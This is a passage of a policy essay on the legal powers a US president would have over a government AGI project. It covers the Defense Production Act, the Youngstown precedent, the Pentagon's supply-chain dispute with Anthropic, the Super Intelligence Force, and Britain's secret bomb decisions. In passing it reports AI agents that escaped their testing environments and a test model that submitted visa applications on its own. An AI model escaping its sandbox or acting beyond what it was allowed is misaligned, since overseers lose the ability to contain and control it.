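The easiest legal route is a contract. Agencies can already buy software and research, and a contract can give officials the right to approve the specification or to hold a copy of the weights and retrain the model themselves. But the company has to agree, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused.

The contract also needs money. Congress is funding the government through a stopgap law that Trump signed on September 2, 2026. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, agencies may not use that money to start any project that had no appropriation in fiscal 2026, so officials would have to present the AGI project as part of something Congress had already funded. That probably wouldn't be hard, because the Pentagon and the Energy Department both have AI programs.

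If a company refused a contract, the president could turn to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept defense orders, give those orders priority, and direct where scarce materials, services and facilities go. The act also allows loans and purchases to expand production. Recent presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly, and a president could easily argue that it covers AGI. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists uses that include the COVID-19 pandemic, clean energy and mineral production. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports that Trump turned to the act in October to raise output of gasoline and diesel.

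Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use the act to claim so much computing hardware that nobody outside its project could train a leading model. The companies would keep the same owners but lose their main business. She adds that people disagree about whether this is feasible, especially if neither Congress nor the courts approve.

It is also unclear whether the act covers a model's behavior. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that a model without its usual refusals is a different product, and that its usage policy is one of its terms of sale. The government could reply that the act covers services as well as goods, and that retraining is a service the company routinely performs. Executives who willfully defied a valid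 order would risk a year in prison, so many would probably comply while their lawyers contested it.

Most of the act's powers expire on December 11, 2026. Congress moved the date from September 30 in a separate clause of the stopgap law. In late November, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that senators expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. That stopgap would extend the expiring powers only if it included a similar clause. A House bill would extend the act for five years. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in the fall of 2025. The 2025 lapse suspended the government's power to require companies to fill its orders first. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, describes this as the lapse's most widely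 felt effect on contractors.

If the act expired, a president could still turn to older laws. President George H. W. Bush did this during the Gulf War, after the act lapsed in 1990. One of the laws he used, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and take over a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. A data center might count as a plant, but lawyers could argue for years about whether a general-purpose AI model is a good meant exclusively for the military.

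The Defense Production Act once contained a broader power to requisition property, which Congress allowed to expire in 1953. Any lawful seizure would also have to satisfy the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at fair market value. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so the government would probably have to pay for the model weights as well as the buildings. At its March valuation, OpenAI alone would cost about $850 billion. Ackerman's plan to take the companies without paying their owners would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

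### The steel seizure case

The president needs legal authority to seize private property, even if the government offers to pay for it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production, so he ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and less than eight weeks after the order, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. The Selective Service Act and the Defense Production Act, as it then stood, allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them.

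Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson than on Black's. Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress. A president who acts with authorization from Congress has the most power. If Congress has been silent, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. When a president acts against the will of Congress, presidential power is "at its lowest ebb". Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes and, in 1947, had declined to authorize seizure.

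An ordinary contract, or a priority order for a model that a company already sells, would have authorization from Congress. An order to retrain the model would probably fall in the zone of twilight, where courts sometimes side with the president. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the president's suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

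Seizing an AI company would be the hardest to defend, because Congress once granted a general power to requisition property and then let it lapse. The government could answer that Congress did not forbid seizures by letting the power lapse, and that it has never considered seizing an AI company. Several justices in the *Youngstown* majority left open whether a president could seize property in a grave emergency if Congress had not addressed the matter. Courts might therefore uphold a seizure during a war with China, but in peacetime the company would have the better case.

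*Youngstown* protects private owners from having the president seize their property without authority from Congress. Justice Jackson wrote in his concurrence that command of the armed forces does not make the president commander in chief of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants". But once the government has bought a model or built its own, no private owner can sue over a seizure, and the president's position becomes much stronger.

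### Directing the system afterward

In a Defense Department project, authority would run from the president, as commander in chief, to the secretary of defense and then to whoever the secretary put in charge. In an Energy Department project, the energy secretary would take the defense secretary's place. No statute assigns the specification of a government AI system to anyone, so it would be an internal directive, like a training manual or the rules that tell soldiers when they may fire. The secretary or a deputy would sign it, and the president could order changes. Military functions are exempt from the public notice and comment that most federal regulations require.

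Even if a specification required obedience only to lawful orders, the president could still influence which orders counted as lawful. An executive order that Trump signed in February 2025 makes the president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law binding on executive branch employees in their official work. If the specification told the system to follow the government's official reading of the law, the system would have to accept the attorney general's opinion that an order was lawful. Staff could instead train the system to judge for itself whether orders are lawful, but their superiors could tell them to stop.

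For most of the past century, Congress could limit the president's control over such a decision by giving it to an independent commission whose members the president could not fire at will. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

That protection is now largely gone. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued to keep her post. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and expressly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion. Sidley Austin's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that such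 protections are unconstitutional for the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* lists the three legal grounds for removing an FTC member. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set the same three for its commissioners, so Congress could no longer give an AGI commission even the independence it gave the Atomic Energy Commission.

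The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it did not let Trump remove Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors. Michigan Public reports in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) that Roberts acknowledged some offices created by Congress have no executive power, and gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples. The Court had earlier described the bank as a "quasi-private entity" with a history going back to the first national banks. A board that approved training runs and specifications for a defense project would have no such history and would plainly be doing executive work. The law firm DLA Piper concludes in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) that the president may now dismiss the heads of most independent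 regulatory agencies at will.

The ruling weakens several of the proposals. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed her board of experts nine months earlier, and the president could now dismiss any member who voted no. The president could probably dismiss the commissioners in the Sanders bill just as easily.

Congress could still make the board's approval a legal condition for training a new model. If a president then fired every member, nobody could give that approval until the Senate confirmed replacements, because the law on temporary appointments excludes most such boards. But a president can fire the dissenters and keep the other members, as Trump did at the FTC, where the Republican commissioners kept working after he fired their Democratic colleagues.

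### Who in Congress would have to know

The Defense Department would probably make a secret AGI project a special access program, which limits who may know of it more tightly than ordinary secrecy rules do. The law on covert action would also apply if the system took part in efforts to influence conditions in another country while hiding the US government's role. Building AGI would not by itself be covert action. The law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics or public opinion.

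| Kind of secrecy | Who in Congress must be told | When |
|---|---|---|
| Special access program | The armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, with more than 150 members in all | 30 days before the program starts, then every year |
| Special access program with normal reporting waived | The chair and senior minority member of each of those four committees, eight people in all, or up to 12 if the leaders of the defense appropriations subcommittees count separately | When the secretary waives normal reporting, with the reasons |
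| Covert action | The two intelligence committees, with roughly 40 members | Normally before the action starts |
| Covert action with restricted notice | Eight people: both parties' leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee | Normally before the action starts; otherwise "in a timely fashion" afterward, with the reasons |

Unlike their predecessors in 1944, officials today have a legal duty to inform Congress. But the reports on special access programs include each program's cost, milestones and a brief description. The law does not require officials to disclose an AI system's specification, so a committee chair could know that the project existed without knowing whether its system would obey an unlawful order.

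None of these members can veto a program. The covert action law expressly does not require the intelligence committees' approval. Congress couldn't easily give a committee a binding veto over other programs either, because the Supreme Court struck down arrangements that let part of Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Members who object during the 30-day wait can complain to the secretary or try to cut off funding.

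Members of Congress can also complain in public. Edmondson told Statecraft that senior members of the national security committees tend to keep secrets, but members talk more when they feel officials have not told them enough. After a 2020 briefing on the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Senator Mike Lee went straight to the television cameras and described the questions he had asked and the answers he got. The Constitution also protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could read a classified specification aloud on the floor. Few members would do this, and the Senate could punish one who did.

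Congress no longer has a committee devoted to defense production or atomic energy, the subjects of the early Cold War laws. The joint committee overseeing the Defense Production Act stopped work in 1977, as Levin (2025) noted in testimony to a House subcommittee, and Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy the same year. Several committees would therefore share responsibility for an AGI project, and some of their members would not know about the parts that other committees oversaw.

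### What Congress and the courts could do

Congress's strongest tool is its control over funding. It could refuse to fund the project, or pass a law forbidding spending on any system that did not follow a stated rule, such as a rule that the system must refuse to search Americans' messages without a warrant. The president would have to sign that law, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto. Informal controls, such as the custom of asking committees to approve transfers of money, are weaker. In 2019 the Pentagon moved $1 billion to the border wall over the objections of the House committees that normally approve such transfers, and the Supreme Court let the spending continue while opponents sued.

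Congress could also write the specification's main rules into an ordinary statute, but it tends to act after the executive branch has. In June 2026, a Senate defense panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's equity stakes, along with an oversight board and required briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*). An AGI project could train and deploy several systems while both chambers considered a similar proposal.

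Senators can ask a nominee to promise that the system will refuse unlawful orders, but the promise is not legally binding. A committee can subpoena the specification. If the administration refuses to comply, its own Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute, and a lawsuit can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not get his testimony until June 2021. Congress can also impeach, but removing a president requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate and has never happened.

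Courts act only when someone with a concrete injury sues. A company whose property the government had seized could sue immediately, as the steel companies did. A citizen who objected to a classified specification probably could not show that it had harmed them, and the government could also claim that the evidence was a state secret. Judges would have a clearer basis for ruling once officials had used the system against an identifiable person, for example if prosecutors used its findings in a criminal trial.

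### An unlawful order on the default path

Suppose the project has taken over a company's model, along with a specification that tells the model to refuse clearly illegal orders. The president orders the model to search the private messages of the other party's candidates without a warrant, and it refuses. The president then asks for the rule to be changed.

The technical staff would be the first to learn of the change, because they would write the new rule and retrain the model or edit its standing instructions. Federal law protects many civil servants who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, but it excludes employees of the NSA and the CIA. The protection might also not help an engineer told to delete a sentence from a specification, because the deletion is probably legal even if the search that follows is not. Staff could report the change to an inspector general,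 but Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge who later found the dismissals unlawful did not reinstate the officials. An engineer who lost a security clearance would also lose the job, and courts rarely review the reasons for revoking a clearance.

The project's director could approve the new wording or restore the old one, but the secretary overseeing the project could overrule the director. The secretary could also refuse the president, who could then replace the secretary with someone more willing. That may take more than one dismissal. In 1973, President Nixon lost his attorney general and deputy attorney general before a third official agreed to fire the prosecutor investigating him, and the public reaction badly damaged his presidency. In a classified project, the public might not learn why a secretary had left.

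The attorney general could make the change unnecessary by declaring the search lawful. In a similar case after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the warrants that a 1978 law required, and about a month later a Justice Department lawyer wrote an opinion that the program was legal. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to recertify the program. Bush renewed it anyway, with the White House counsel signing in place of the attorney general. Bush agreed to changes only after Comey, the director of the FBI and other officials prepared to resign.

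The president could therefore write the rule, change it, and overturn anyone else's version. A later president could reverse the change just as easily. Criminal law would be a weak deterrent because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. The officials who carried out the search would have no such immunity, but the president could pardon them for federal crimes.

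A few members of Congress might know about the project, and fewer still about the new rule. Senator Jay Rockefeller was one of the small group told about Bush's surveillance program. In July 2003 he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult his staff, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The program continued. Congress would have to pass a law to overturn the rule, and it could hardly do so before most members had heard of the problem. Most members did not learn of Bush's program until the New York Times revealed it in December 2005.

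A court could forbid the search if one of the candidates found out about it and sued. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that Bush's program was illegal, in a case brought by journalists, lawyers and scholars who believed the NSA was listening to their calls. An appeals court threw out that decision the next year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to their calls.

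## What has the US government done so far to shape the values of AI systems?

No government AGI project exists yet, so nobody knows how far a president would go in rewriting its specification. But since July 2025 the Trump administration has repeatedly tried to influence what companies' models say, what they refuse to do and who may limit their use. Officials in the White House and the Pentagon started all of these efforts. The companies still write their own specifications and train their own models.

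### Neutral models for federal agencies

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. The models must be "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

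Few people would object to requiring accuracy, but what counts as neutral depends on who defines it. The order's description of DEI, which it calls a dogma, includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism that many scholars consider research findings. It names no conservative dogma. An accurate summary of research on racial discrimination in housing might therefore fail the neutrality test, depending on which official read it.

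The order is less strict than its title suggests. It allows developers to build in a partisan judgment if the user asks for it or can readily see it. The rules don't cover models sold to the public, but they may still affect them, because companies that sell much the same model to everyone have a reason to train it only once.

The White House wrote the two principles, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the president's executive office, wrote the guidance on applying them. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance in December 2025. It requires agencies to put the principles into their contracts and collect basic documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that violate the principles.

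Each agency judges whether its own vendors comply with the order. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. No outside body reviews that judgment unless the vendor sues. The order also lets OMB make exceptions for national security systems, where most proposals would put an AGI project.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

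The military's dispute with Anthropic was about which uses a vendor could forbid. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic allowed the department some uses that it denied the public, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed, describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used the model.

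In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical, so better models might remove it. Anthropic was also asking the government to accept a stricter rule on surveillance than Congress had made.

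Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made the department's position general policy on January 9, 2026. In a memo with a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This language allows only lawful uses, but it leaves the department to decide what is lawful, and a vendor that can't see how the department uses its model can't check whether those uses are legal.

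Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. That second threat implied that Anthropic was essential, which conflicted with labeling it a danger to national security. Amodei refused on February 26, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

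More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belonged to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth then posted that companies that do business with the military were forbidden to do any business with Anthropic. Within days, agencies with no part in the dispute, including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, stopped using Claude.

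The formal justification came later, in a four-page memo dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and had wanted an approval role in operations, referring to its suggestion that officials call Anthropic for permission if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

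Michael's last complaint concerned the January 3 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and Michael wrote that this raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

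### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two statutes. A 2010 law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued there as well as in California.

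In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. By then the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining reason for the ban was that officials didn't trust the company, largely because it had criticized them in public. Lin held that the ban was unlawful retaliation for speech and that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first. She also found that the company did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

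The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution and to refuse certain tasks, and those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority considered this enough to count as manipulating a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

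Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" and could not access a model after delivering it. The majority answered that the military could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and that the department would need new versions, each of which Anthropic would train. It also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The two courts disagree on the free speech claim but not on the definition of a supply-chain risk, because the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law.

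The two courts also describe the technology similarly. Both say that a deployed model doesn't change by itself and that a developer influences the next version by training it. Lin found this reassuring because the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The majority saw the developer's influence as the risk, with some reason, since tests can miss a hidden disposition. One of its examples was weaker, because the best-documented refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Lin noted that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and she found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

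The larger problem with the majority's reasoning is that it applies to every AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. A secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each use of Claude. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer had argued in May that the government could simply choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs.

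Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that words such as "sabotage" limited the 2018 law to deliberate, deceptive subversion, and that Congress had not meant it to cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of a contractor's restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The ruling bears directly on the test case of an unlawful presidential order, because a vendor that trains its model to refuse such an order has built in the kind of restriction the majority described. The department has asked only for lawful uses, so a court might object if the department excluded a company for refusing to help with a crime. But the department would probably argue that the order was lawful, and the vendor would have to risk its government business to disagree.

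Fifteen outside briefs in the appeal supported Anthropic, and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google. The brief supporting the government came from a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first term. The lawyer argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public.

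On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether to take the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. The label stands until a court rules otherwise, and according to MeriTalk, it prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

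The government still wanted Anthropic's technology despite the ban. In April, while the government was defending the ban in court, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the NSA and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports cited by Lin. OpenAI had also announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth could therefore get what he wanted without rewriting any company's specification, by choosing among vendors and punishing the one that refused as a warning to the others.

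### Reviews and an accord

The administration has relied on cooperation with the rest of the industry. The most developed example is the voluntary reviews set up by the June 2026 executive order. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department manages these reviews and has used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The tests cover cyber abilities, not whose instructions a model follows. The framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders couldn't tell whether reviewers also objected to what a model would refuse.

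In late September, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House and asked them to sign an accord on safety. The accord is one page long and has no penalties or timeline, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined. Anthropic signed less than a week after losing its appeal against the Pentagon. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", implying that it isn't legally binding.

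Curi reports that officials defend relying on companies to police themselves because they expect outside audits and direct reports to company boards to have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of government oversight. Presumably a company that hid an auditor's warning from investors could face lawsuits and fines. This might work for accidents that would hurt the share price, but it would do little about a model that obeyed an unlawful government order, since obedience might be good for business.

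Trump also issued an order on September 29 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government, as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The administration therefore uses "super intelligence" for both ordinary commercial AI and systems far more capable than human experts.

### The Super Intelligence Force

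On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The Force has no statutory authority and no budget. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

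Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, will also lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as companies. Those groups can advise the Force but have no vote.

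The Force cannot order a company to do anything, but companies have good reason to take its requests seriously because its leaders have considerable powers in their own jobs. Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, and he was present when both companies signed the accord. Michael helps decide which vendors the military trusts.

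At its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", the closest the Force has come to addressing whose orders an AI system should follow. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

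Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules). The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a "failure to take responsibility", although no statute authorizes the Force to impose penalties.

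The Force's members disagree about how much to regulate AI. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the Commerce reviews. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, and Michael worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition among the leading companies. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight" between Trump and anyone else on the need to win. He also argued that fixed rules could soon become obsolete, and suggested that the Force might recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies.

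These disagreements are about how much to restrain the companies, and none of the reported factions wants to restrain the president. Michael has opposed both rules that would slow AI companies down and attempts by companies to set rules for the military. The Force does not appear to have published any recommendations yet.

### What Congress contributed

| Step | Who took it | Legal basis | What the public could see |
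|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for buying neutral models, 2025 | The president and OMB | The president's authority over federal purchasing | The order and the guidance |
| Ban and supply-chain labels for Anthropic, early 2026 | The president and the secretary of defense | Statutes of 2010 and 2018 for the labels | The announcements; most of the reasons emerged in court |
| Model reviews, from June 2026 | The president, the Commerce Department and the NSA | An executive order and the companies' consent | The order, but not the framework or the classified tests |
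| White House accord, September 2026 | The president and company leaders | None | The signers and the lack of penalties |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | The president | None | Its leaders, its deadline and accounts of its first meeting |

Congress did not initiate or vote on any of these steps. The supply-chain labels and the export controls that forced Fable 5 off the market were based on statutes, but Congress had written those laws for general purposes. It passed the 2010 provision out of concern that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack, and the department's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". In 2026, Hegseth used the provision in a dispute over contract terms with a company in San Francisco.

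The 2010 law required Hegseth to notify congressional committees, and he sent them letters when he made the designation. The law also required him to determine that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available, but according to the Northern District of California, the letters did not describe which measures he had considered. The committees had no power to approve or reject the designation.

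Congress's one step on AGI so far has been to ask the military for a policy rather than write one itself. The defense policy act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to form a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, and to report its findings to Congress by January 31, 2027. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The bills on testing, nationalization and public ownership have not become law.

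The administration has been far more open than the managers of the atomic bomb project were. Trump and Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic publicly, and companies and reporters knew about the reviews, the accord and the Force almost at once. The administration has kept the tests themselves and officials' reasons secret. The department showed Anthropic the documents behind its designation only after the company sued, and the emails between Michael and Amodei became public through the same litigation. These disclosures depended on a private company having the money and legal standing to go to court. If the government had owned Claude, Michael and Amodei would have been colleagues, and their argument over surveillance might have stayed classified.

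### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. The most immediate change will be in the committees, where Democratic chairs will decide which hearings to hold and which subpoenas to send. They could ask for the review framework, the Force's charter and the Pentagon's records on Anthropic. Senior Democrats already get many of the notices about secret defense programs, but while in the minority they can't schedule a hearing or issue a subpoena by themselves.

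The timing gives the new majorities a chance to act. The Pentagon's report on advanced AI is due the month they take over, and the Force's 120 days end a few weeks later. If the expected stopgap spending law passes in December, the next Congress will write the spending bill that follows and could use it to forbid spending on a particular use of AI, such as mass surveillance of Americans. Trump could veto the bill, but that might shut down part of the government.

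Members of Congress may prefer to attach their AI proposals to the annual defense policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Separate AI legislation would be harder to pass, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and Trump could veto it without also rejecting the defense bill.

Congress could undo much of the September appeals ruling with a fairly small amendment. If it limited the 2018 law to adversaries, as it did with the 2010 law, or required proof of an intent to subvert, the secretary could no longer use the 2018 law against a company merely for training refusals into its model. The department could still decline to buy that company's products. Congress could also write Anthropic's two limits into law, which would bind the department regardless of its vendor or contract. The limits would then apply even to a model the government built for itself, with no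 vendor to insist on them.

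## Does the atomic precedent apply to AI and to other countries?

Congress knew little about the atomic bomb partly because the United States was at war. But Britain decided to build its own bomb in peacetime, and Parliament had no vote on the decision either, even though ministers sat in Parliament and regularly answered questions there.

### Britain's bomb

During the war, Winston Churchill treated the bomb as a matter for the prime minister alone. In March 1944 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for it, suggested telling the ministers for the Army, Navy and Air Force about it. Churchill replied, "I do not agree." According to *The Nuclear Certificate*, the introduction to a British Academy collection of cabinet papers, no British cabinet or cabinet committee took part in any nuclear decision until Clement Attlee became prime minister in July 1945. They had no part in Britain's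 consent to the bombing of Japan, which Churchill gave by initialing a note.

Attlee consulted slightly more people. In August 1945 he set up a committee of ministers, GEN 75, but it did not report to the full cabinet, and other ministers may not have known it existed. In December it approved a reactor to make plutonium, although nobody had formally decided to build a bomb. The following October it considered a plant to enrich uranium, which would cost £30 million to £40 million. The British Academy's *Chronology* records that Hugh Dalton, who ran the Treasury, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, argued that the country could not afford it. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin overrode them, saying, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." An adviser who was there recalled those words on television in 1982, but they are not in the official minutes.

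A different committee, GEN 163, made the formal decision on January 8, 1947, at its only meeting. Attlee and five other ministers agreed that work on atomic weapons should go ahead in special secrecy. Dalton and Cripps were not members. *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay on the UK government's history blog, calls the absence of the spending ministers "no coincidence". Attlee wanted a bomb because the American law of 1946 had cut Britain off from atomic information, NATO did not yet exist, and he could not be sure that the United States would defend Britain. But he avoided a second argument about the cost by leaving out the two ministers most likely to start one.

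Parliament waited 16 months for an announcement. In April 1948 the Labour member Emrys Hughes asked how spending on the bomb compared with spending on peaceful uses of atomic energy. According to Hansard (1948), the official record of debates, the minister of supply answered that he could not make the comparison because nearly all the research served both. On May 12 the defense minister, A. V. Alexander, replied to an arranged question that "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons, are being developed". When the questioner asked for more information, Alexander said only that giving it would not be in the public interest (Hansard, 1948). Hughes asked about the bomb's cost again the next year, and Alexander sent him a copy of the earlier answer (Hansard, 1949).

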